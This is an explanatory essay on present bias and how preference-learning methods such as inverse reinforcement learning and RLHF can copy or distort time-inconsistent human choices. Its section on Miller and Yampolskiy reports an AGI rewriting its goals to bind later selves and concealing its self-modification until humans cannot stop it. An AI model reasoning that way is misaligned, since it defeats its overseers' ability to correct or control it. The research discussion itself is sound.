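# Present bias and time-inconsistent preferences in AI systems that learn what people want

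## Time-inconsistent preferences and how machines learn what people want

Present bias is the extra weight people give to what happens now over what happens later. It is the usual source of time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, without having learned anything new in between. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) gives the example of a dieter who plans to skip rich weekend meals but cannot resist one as the weekend approaches. Economists and psychologists have studied such reversals for decades, mostly in choices about money, food, work and saving. These reversals matter to computer science because many AI systems infer what people want from their choices, and the dieter chooses differently on Saturday than he or she would have on Monday.

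### Discounting and the preference reversal

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that a person puts on a reward at delay t, with D(0) = 1. A payment of x dollars at delay t is then worth D(t) · x today, if value simply rises in proportion to money. Three forms of the function turn up again and again:

- Exponential: D(t) = γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. Each extra day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value.
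- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0. The first days of waiting cost proportionally more than later ones.
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta: D(t) = βδᵗ for every t above 0. Here δ does the work of γ, and β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that is not immediate.

The exponential form came first. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937, and economists adopted it quickly. However, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), points out that Samuelson had called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind.

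The standard argument against exponential discounting as a description of people uses a pair of choices. Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer an extra ten dollars for waiting one more day, but the second is set 30 days later. The table shows what each payment is worth today under four discount functions, with t in days.

| Discount function | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
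|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 108.90 | 73.97 | 80.55 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 99.00 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.67 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 0.999 | 100 | 98.90 | 87.34 | 95.98 |

The first exponential chooser waits in both cases. The second takes the $100 in both cases and is absurdly impatient, valuing $100 a month away at about $4, but never has a change of mind. Impatience means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, and a person can have any amount of it and still be consistent. Cheung (2024) concludes in *Time Preference* that differences in exponential discounting predict how far-sighted people's choices are in general, but not temptation or failures of self-control.

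The other two choosers do reverse, but at different times. With k = 0.2, the hyperbolic chooser is indifferent five days before the $100 falls due and prefers it from then on. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only on the day itself, when β reduces the value of the $110 but not the $100. For rewards one day apart, the simple hyperbola produces a reversal only if it is very steep, with k above 0.1, which makes $100 in a month worth less than $25 now. The quasi-hyperbolic form gets the same reversal from β alone and can add almost no further discounting over long delays, as the last row shows.

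Strotz (1955) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that only exponential discounting guarantees that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. Suppose that in 1956 a consumer decides how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1957, the consumer will choose the same division only if the relative weight of the two years has stayed the same as both drew closer. If D(t) is the weight given to spending t years away, this holds at every distance only if the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) is constant, which makes D(t) the exponential function γᵗ.

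The proof assumes that the weight depends on how far off a date is, and that the same function applies every day. In Strotz's example, a person may care more about champagne on a birthday than on other days, but that weight is tied to the calendar date and doesn't change as the date approaches, so it causes no inconsistency. Plans can become inconsistent if the discount function changes as the agent ages. Frederick and colleagues note that someone who discounts at one constant rate this year and a different constant rate next year is exponential in both years but inconsistent between them. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) works out which age-dependent discount functions keep plans consistent.

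### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Once a person's preferences reverse, "what is best by their own preferences" no longer picks out a single course of action. Skalse and Abate (2025) show this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. An agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. After buying, it can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to rewards now, one step later and two steps later.

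Seen from the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1,

which beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, everything is one step nearer, and exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1,

which is worse than going home. The cost has doubled in weight, from 1/2 to 1, while the benefit has only gone from 1/3 to 1/2.

The outcome depends on how the agent handles the coming reversal. A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, so it buys a membership expecting to use it, then goes home, 1 worse off than if it had never bought one. A sophisticated agent works backwards and sees that it would go home even as a member, having paid 1 for nothing, so it goes home at once without buying. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, buying the membership and then exercising even though exercise no longer looks worthwhile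 when the time comes.

Sophistication keeps the agent from paying for a membership it won't use, but the agent still doesn't exercise. Strotz described another strategy, which is to commit oneself in advance. A forfeit of 2 for skipping the session would be enough here, because going home would then be worth −2 and exercising −1. The sophisticated agent would foresee that, buy the membership, exercise, and never pay the forfeit.

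None of these distinctions arises for an exponential discounter. If the plan has positive value at the start, then −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) is above 0, so −16 + 30γ, the value of exercising once the membership is paid for, must also be above 0. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that naive, sophisticated and resolute behaviour all coincide with ordinary optimal behaviour under exponential discounting. The arithmetic does not settle which of the two evaluations of exercise should count as the agent's real preference.

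### How strong present bias is in people

Much of the early evidence came from asking people how much money they would want in return for waiting. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, whereas an exponential discounter would have given the same rate each time. But there may be another reason that rates fall as the wait gets longer. Daniel Read found that people discount more in total over two years when the period is split into three eight-month pieces, and that the rate does not decline from one piece to the next. Choice reversals are stronger evidence than falling rates, and experimenters have found them in both humans and pigeons.

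Even there, participants in most experiments answer both questions in one session, and the researcher infers that someone who now prefers $110 in 31 days would switch if asked again a month later. A more direct test is to wait the month and ask again. Cheung recommends such longitudinal designs only for studies mainly concerned with how robust present bias is, since they are harder to run and participants drop out.

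The usual measure of present bias is β, where 1 means none and lower values mean more. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies. They estimated β for money at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For rewards other than money, the estimate was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Leaving ordinary discounting aside, a person with a β of 0.938 would choose an immediate payment over a delayed one up to about 7 per cent larger. At 0.750, they would choose an immediate reward over a delayed one up to a third larger.

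Cheung and colleagues find that present bias is stronger for real work than for money, but weaker than for things people consume. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) looked only at experiments in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They found an average β of roughly 0.88 to 0.91 for tedious tasks, compared with a value close to 1 for money.

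Present bias for money may appear weak because people don't always spend money when they receive it. The models concern the moment at which someone enjoys or suffers something, but a payment that arrives today may go toward next month's rent. An experimenter who estimates β from dated payments therefore has to assume that people consume the money when they get it. A boring task is unpleasant while the person is doing it, so present bias measured with such tasks is probably a better guide to exercise and dieting. All of these estimates are averages over studies that differ a good deal. In an earlier round of their work, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students, who supply a large share of the data.

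### How a machine infers wants from choices

A reward function assigns numerical scores to states or actions to represent what an agent wants. In the gym example, the scores are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit and 0 for going home. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as "buy at the start, go home once a member". A learner can observe the policy, or samples from it, but not the reward function.

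To infer what a person wants from what they do, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants produce their actions. This assumption matters because, as in the gym example, the same reward function leads to three different policies depending on whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a behavioural model in reverse, working from observed behaviour to the reward function that would have produced it. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. One is to imitate a person, and the inferred reward function then need not match what the person wants, as long as it helps the machine copy the behaviour. The other is to find out what the person wants, which does require a match. Several reward functions can lead to the same policy, so even unlimited data may not show which one is the person's.

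The most common behavioural model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It holds that people pick better options more often and err only at random. In symbols, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The number α sets how reliable the person is. (Many papers write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β of present bias.) At α = 0 the person chooses blindly. With α = 1, an option worth 1 more than its only rival wins about 73 per cent of the time, and with α = 5 more than 99 per cent.

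The learner can invert the formula to infer values from choice frequencies. If a person takes the first of two options 73 times in 100, and the learner assumes α = 1, the inferred difference in value is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This shortcut does not work for longer chains of decisions, so a typical algorithm tries candidate reward functions, computes the probability of the observed actions under each, and favours those that make the actions likely. A Bayesian version multiplies that probability by the prior probability of the reward function.

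Q includes a discount function, which is exponential with a fixed γ in the standard model and in most work on IRL. Skalse and Abate define versions of noisy rationality for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents by computing Q differently for each. For a noisy naive agent at the gym, with α = 1, buying is worth 1 more than going home at the start, but after buying, going home is worth 1 more than exercising. The agent buys with probability 0.73 and, having bought, goes home with probability 0.73.

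Instead of watching people act, a system can ask them to compare two things. The usual model for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is noisy rationality with two options and α = 1. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) affects the result, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The system learns the scores by adjusting r to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible.

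Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to the outputs of an AI model. Usually, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such judgements to fit a second network, the reward model, which predicts a score r for any answer, including answers nobody has compared. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to shift a policy towards higher reward. Here the policy is the language model and the reward is the predicted score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. Some developers collect ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, instead of comparisons.

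The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate term for delay. If A is $100 today and B is $110 tomorrow, r(A) and r(B) are each a single score for the payment and its date, as the person saw them when choosing.

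## How present bias gets into what the machine learns

How an AI system learns from people's choices determines whether it takes on their present bias. A system that imitates people copies their preference reversals. A system that infers a reward function by assuming people are noisily rational stays consistent over time, but their bias distorts the reward it infers, and it may then pursue that reward more effectively than they would. A system that also fits an exponential discount rate is consistent but much too impatient.

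All three cases use the same made-up person, who repeatedly chooses between an option worth 10 and an option worth 15 that comes a day later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and makes random errors according to the noisy-rationality formula with α = 1. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the same combination. When the smaller option is available immediately, the person compares 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and takes the smaller option 92 per cent of the time. When it is ten days away, they compare 10/11 = 0.91 with 15/12 = 1.25 and take the smaller option 42 per cent of the time.

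### Imitating the choices

Suppose developers train a system to predict this person's next choice, and its input includes the delay before each option. With enough data, it will predict a 92 per cent chance that the person takes the smaller option when choosing on the day, and a 42 per cent chance when choosing ten days ahead. It has learned the reversal, but nothing in its training indicates which choice is the plan and which is the lapse.

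Language models start out imitating people, because developers first train them to predict human writing. Some researchers also make models imitate human choices on purpose. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments to predict and simulate human behaviour. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), a language model played children in the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have one sweet at once or more by waiting. The simulated two-year-olds nearly always took the one sweet, while some of the three-year-olds waited.

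A general-purpose model can also copy a bias that nobody meant it to. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies had exactly the same value, but that people preferred, say, 11 units of one to 12 of the other. The models then favoured the popular currency themselves, though less so when this would halve their expected winnings. They favoured it even when people had reportedly chosen 12 units of it over 11 of the other, which reveals no preference for either currency. In another experiment, the models read reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the report, the more the models showed, even though the text described it as a bias. These experiments did not test choices involving delay, and the models read about the human behaviour in a prompt,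 so the results are only indirect evidence about what models pick up in training.

Language models seem more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-item questionnaire and found discount rates (k) below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. With delays in days, $100 a month away is then worth at least $87 to the model and about $72 to a person. This may be because writing contains a lot of advice about saving and self-control, so a model that imitates writing may copy how people talk about waiting more than how they act. The questionnaire can't show whether the models reverse their preferences, because every item compares a payment today with a later one.

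The models' patience is not stable either. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. It chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared, whereas leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, shifted towards later options when the prompt was future-oriented. A model trained on text from many kinds of people can imitate a patient person or an impatient one, so it may not have a single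 discount function to measure.

### Inferring a reward without looking at delay

Now suppose the learner wants the reward behind the choices. It records which option the person took but not how far away the options were, and it assumes noisy rationality with α = 1. If 80 per cent of the recorded choices are on-the-spot choices and the rest come from ten days ahead, the smaller option wins

0.8 × 0.924 + 0.2 × 0.416 = 0.822

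of the time. From this frequency the learner infers that the smaller option is better by ln(0.822/0.178), or about 1.5, when it is actually worse by 5. Other mixtures give other answers:

| Share of choices made on the spot | How often the smaller option wins | Inferred advantage of the smaller option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | −0.34 |
| 10% | 47% | −0.13 |
| 17% | 50% | about 0 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.71 |
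| 80% | 82% | 1.53 |
| 100% | 92% | 2.50 |

The person is the same in every row. Only the moment of sampling changes, and it decides which option the learner thinks they want.

A small share of on-the-spot choices is enough to flip the sign, because hyperbolic discounting also makes choices made in advance look noisier. Ten days ahead, both options are discounted to about a tenth of their value, so the same amount of random error nearly hides the difference between them. The person's plans look almost random, and a modest number of decisive choices in the moment can outweigh them. With less random error (α = 10), the sign flips when 48 per cent of choices are made on the spot, instead of 17 per cent.

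A discount rate of k = 1 per day is extreme. For a milder case, take β = 0.75, the average that Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimated for rewards other than money, with no further discounting, and let the later option be worth 12. On the spot, the person compares 10 with 9 and takes the smaller option 73 per cent of the time. In advance, they compare 7.5 with 9 and take it 18 per cent of the time. The learner now gets the preference backwards once more than 58 per cent of the choices are made on the spot. At 80 per cent, it infers that the smaller option is better by 0.5, when it is worse by 2. The effect can therefore occur without extreme impatience, but it does need data weighted towards choices made on the spot, as clicks and viewing time on recommendation platforms probably are.

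More data will not help, since it will only make the learner's estimate settle more firmly on the wrong number. Letting the learner estimate α as well doesn't help either. The predicted frequency depends on α multiplied by the difference in value, so a different α rescales the difference without changing its sign. Evans and colleagues illustrate the general problem with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. Similarly, the learner in the example predicts the overall frequency of 82 per cent exactly, even though its estimate is wrong.

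Arguably, −5 is not the true answer, because it counts both rewards at full value and ignores the delay. In an interview by Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party, and asks whether this is a bias or the value of living for the moment. Either way, the inferred figure of 1.5 doesn't match the person's preferences, which put the smaller option 2.5 ahead when it is available immediately and 0.34 behind from ten days away. The learner's 1.5 depends on how many choices of each kind happened to be recorded.

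Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but does not reach the learner, such as the day of the week or the month. They prove that whenever there is hidden context, a learner that uses the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. With only two options, the winner is the one people took in more than half of the recorded choices. The ranking therefore depends on how many choices the data collector records from each moment of choosing.

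RLHF began with a similar simplification. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips and modelled their choices by summing each clip's reward without discounting. They noted that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that inferring the rater's discount function would also be reasonable. The clips lasted one or two seconds, so the simplification can't have made much difference. It could matter more when someone rates a diet plan just after reading it and then has to follow it for months. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists hyperbolic discounting among the systematic biases that the usual formula treats as uniform noise, and warns that a model trained on such judgements may reproduce or even amplify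 those biases.

The example shows how amplification could happen. If the person makes 80 per cent of their choices on the spot, they get the larger option 18 per cent of the time, for an average value of 10.9 per choice. A system that maximises the learned reward picks the smaller option every time, for an average of 10, even when asked ten days ahead, when the person would usually have chosen to wait. Its choices never reverse, and they leave the person slightly worse off than if they had gone on choosing for themselves. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from them.

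Such a system can become inconsistent if the description of each option includes its delay. A reward model can then learn both that 10 now beats 15 tomorrow and that 15 in eleven days beats 10 in ten days, without averaging the two preferences. If the system rescores the options each day, counting delays from that day, it will plan to wait for the 15 but take the 10 when day ten arrives, much like an imitator.

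### Fitting an exponential discount rate

Some learners allow for impatience by fitting a discount factor γ to the person's choices. Suppose the learner has the correct values for two options, 10 and 15. If the person prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, 10 is greater than 15γ, so γ is below 2/3. With that discount factor, a reward of 100 in ten days is worth less than 100 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7, but the person, who discounts hyperbolically, values it at 100/11, or about 9.1. At thirty days, the fitted value is below 0.001 and the person's value is about 3.2.

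These are the most patient values that fit the preference. Matching the on-the-spot frequency of 92 per cent requires 10 − 15γ = 2.5, so γ = 0.5. With this γ, 100 in ten days is worth about 0.1. A system that acted on this factor would give almost no weight to anything more than a week away, even though the person it learned from might grab a treat today and still pay into a pension.

Choices made in advance do little to correct the error. With γ = 0.5, the learner predicts that the person will choose the smaller option almost exactly half the time at ten days' distance, because it values both options at almost nothing. The person actually chooses it 42 per cent of the time, a difference the learner can attribute to noise. From the advance choices alone, the learner would have estimated γ at about 0.82 and valued 100 in ten days at 14, overstating the person's patience at that distance. The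 estimate again depends on when the choices were made, even though this learner is given the delays.

The exponential form causes the problem, and a learner that can fit other forms may avoid it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) takes the reward as known and infers the discount function from the moments when someone switches from one action to another, since the two actions must be equally valuable then. The person in the example would switch, random error aside, when the smaller option is one day away, because 10/2 and 15/3 are both 5. If the learner assumes a hyperbola, that observation gives k = 1. An exponential discounter never switches between these two options, so no value of γ could explain the switch.

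A learner seldom knows the reward in advance, so errors in the discount factor, γ, and the reward can offset each other. An algorithm with the wrong discount factor will still look for a reward that explains the preferences. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect that learning works best when the algorithm discounts as the rater did. But they are sceptical of fixing γ below 1 by hand, because nobody can observe a rater's discount factor and people do not usually discount exponentially. They call their guidance speculative because the field had no rigorous treatment of discounting in this kind of learning.

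*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies learning from demonstrations by several experts who may share a reward but plan over different horizons. When the assumed discount factors are wrong, one common method finds either no reward that reproduces the experts' behaviour or only one, up to an added constant, which may not be the true reward. So even when the learned reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, the learner may not have separated the experts' impatience from what they want.

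### An AI with time-inconsistent preferences of its own

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy consider what would happen if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself had preferences that reverse. An AGI is a machine with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's. They complain that AGI theorists borrow economists' exponential discount function and so assume, without noticing, that a rational AGI would agree with its later self.

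Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t), where t is in days. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that this is not irrational in the economists' sense. At each moment the agent does what it most prefers, and its preferences are complete and transitive, meaning that it can rank any two options and its rankings never run in a circle. In their view, its preferences on Monday and Tuesday simply differ, as those of two rational people may.

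They see three ways an AGI could get its utility function, the numerical scale of what it wants. The function could emerge unpredictably from the code, it could come from human brains, or the programmers could choose it deliberately. They think an emergent function would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it treats all discount functions as about equally likely and assumes that the AGI discounts by delay in the first place. An AGI that gave the same weight to results at every date would be consistent. If the function comes from human brains, inconsistency carries over when the AGI copies human choices, but the reward learner that ignored delay learned a distorted goal and showed no preference reversals.

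Miller and Yampolskiy consider what an AGI would do if it had time-inconsistent preferences and knew it. They start from an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an AGI would normally protect its utility function from change, since a successor with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Omohundro allows exceptions where a change would improve how other agents behave, for instance by making the AGI impossible to blackmail. To an AGI with time-inconsistent preferences, its later selves are in some sense other agents, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before they can undo its plans.

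The repair is simple in theory. The AGI replaces the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since it made the change. If the agent in the example does this on Monday, then m = 1 on Tuesday, so the 16 gets a weight of 1/2 and the 30 a weight of 1/3. They are worth 8 and 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits. Each date's weight now stays fixed as time passes, which makes the agent resolute.

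Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make this repair, at least at first. Its creators may have locked the utility function because they believed they had got it right. The AGI might dislike changing itself, or might find that the change would require giving up something else it cares about. It might be hiding its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it. Or it might be in a hurry, because the universe is expanding and an AGI that wants as much of it as possible permanently loses some resources with every nanosecond it spends on anything else.

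The AGI might also prefer to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could deliberately leave that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or corrupted information. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that the predecessor had been better placed to decide. Since the two mostly agree, the later self might follow the old plan to avoid making a bad mistake on its own. This only works if the earlier self can foresee the situations that will come up, and an AGI that has made itself less intelligent may choose badly in situations it didn't foresee.

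Even the repair may not fully work, because m depends on a clock. Clocks run slower at very high speed or near a black hole, so a later self that disliked its instructions could try to change how much time counts as having passed. An AGI that sent a copy of itself to another star might find, when the copy returned, that it had aged less than the original and now preferred different trade-offs.

All this assumes that the agent foresees its reversals. A naive agent would trust its later self and could steadily lose money. In the example, if it already held the 16, it would pay up to 2 on Monday to swap it for the 30 and up to 1 on Tuesday to swap back. Selves that disagree also don't have to sabotage each other. People with different preferences often bargain or follow conventions, and successive selves might do something similar, although a later self can't punish an earlier one. Credit would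 also remove some of the conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. Such an agent would wait for the 30 and borrow against it if it wanted to spend on Tuesday, though its preferences could still reverse over things it can't borrow.

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose one with time-consistent preferences, since this would make alignment somewhat simpler. This would keep the AGI from conflicting with its future self, but it would not prevent a distorted reward, because a system that has learned to prefer the 10 to the 15 is still time-consistent.

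## What choices can and cannot reveal, even with unlimited data

The learners described so far lacked information, such as how far in the future the options were, or assumed the wrong discount function. Better records would remove some of their errors, but others would remain even with a complete record of everything the person would ever do. Several accounts of what the person wants can fit the same record, and they can imply that an AI system should do opposite things.

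### A complete record of behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still wide open.

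For a present-biased person, the table would contain Monday's plan and Saturday's lapse, along with what the person would do in every other circumstance. No entry would be marked as a mistake, so a system that imitated the table would copy the lapses too. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human error to determine which parts of the behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't distinguish between error models that predict the same behaviour.

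He thought the standard assumption of random error was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that cognitive science would supply the missing model, and thought progress there was more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

Steinhardt and Evans's *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example in which a better error model does help. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing it brings a reward R, which the learner is trying to infer. Each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. Alice waits until the last day to write the paper.

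A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. A learner that assumes noisy rationality therefore counts each day of waiting as evidence that R is below 1, and after six days it is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper. When she then writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. A second learner that allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

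Hyperbolic discounting could produce this behaviour. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Writing today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, while writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. If she is naive, she puts it off every day until the last one, then writes because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not writing. This explanation was available to the second learner only because its designers had included hyperbolic discounting among the possibilities.

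Long-term plans are also hard to infer because most of the available data are snapshots of many people, with few long records of any one person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say on Monday that they will exercise on Saturday, and that 40 out of a different 100 people exercise on Saturday. These figures can't show whether 20 of the 60 planners in each hundred gave up, or whether all 60 stayed at home and the 40 who had made no plan went. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with election polls, where a candidate's support may rise by 2 per cent because 6 per cent switched to the candidate and 4 per cent switched away.

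Some online services follow individuals for years, but only while they are online. Such a service might record that a student read course notes every evening, but not the exam the student passed or the internship that followed, so an AI system learning from these records would have no data on the rewards of that effort.

Even a full record of someone's choices may not reveal what they want if the learner aims only to predict those choices well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring it below 99. It would then score lower than the first model, even though the first would wrongly predict that the person would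 ignore a short cut to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the right model may not predict the finer details of behaviour best, though they accept that it is reasonable to expect the way someone studies to reveal their goal. They point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted it better.

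Rohin Shah, who republished both posts in a series on value learning, notes that Christiano's complete lookup table would at least remove the worry about short records. It would not settle the case of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in all these imagined situations. People who reject that theory rely on general knowledge about addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans doubt anyone can easily turn into a formal assumption.

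### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which is another name for the behavioural model, takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

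For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without prior information about the planner.

This ignorance can lead to large regret, which is the difference between the value the best policy would have achieved and the value the chosen policy does achieve. For any reward function R, the best result under its negative, −R, is the worst result under R, so a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

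Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI system does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. For example, with a single choice between two options and rewards from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2. If one option is worth 1 and the other −1, tossing a coin still leaves an expected regret of 1.

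Present bias is a less artificial example than a planner that ignores its input. Consider someone who often passes a doughnut shop. One account is that they value health and discount hyperbolically. A doughnut brings pleasure worth 4 and causes harm worth 7 a day later, and the discount function is 1/(1 + t), with t in days. In the shop, eating one is worth 4 − 7/2 = 0.5, so they eat it. If they must commit a day ahead, it is worth 4/2 − 7/3 = −0.33, so they decline.

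The other account is that the person values doughnuts, plans well and doesn't discount at all. The harm counts for only 3.5, so a doughnut is worth 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 however far away it is. They also enjoy turning down a doughnut in advance, and that enjoyment is worth 0.83. In the shop they favour eating by 0.5, and a day ahead they are against it by 0.33, exactly as before.

Under noisy rationality, the two accounts give the same probability for every choice. Yet a system using the first account would keep doughnuts away from the person, while a system using the second would bring the person one. The preference reversal can't show which account is right, because both explain it.

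The usual answer to such ambiguity is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then describe three absurd pairs that are compatible with any person:

- A planner that always returns the person's actual policy, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing.
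- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
- An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do.

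Any program for a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs.

Favoring simpler accounts also doesn't separate a sensible account from its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with a person's choices, so is (−p, −R), in which the planner treats every reward as its negative. The program for this second pair needs little more than two extra minus signs. In the first doughnut account, the pleasure of 4 would become a displeasure, the harm of 7 would become a benefit, and the person would mostly pick whatever they value less.

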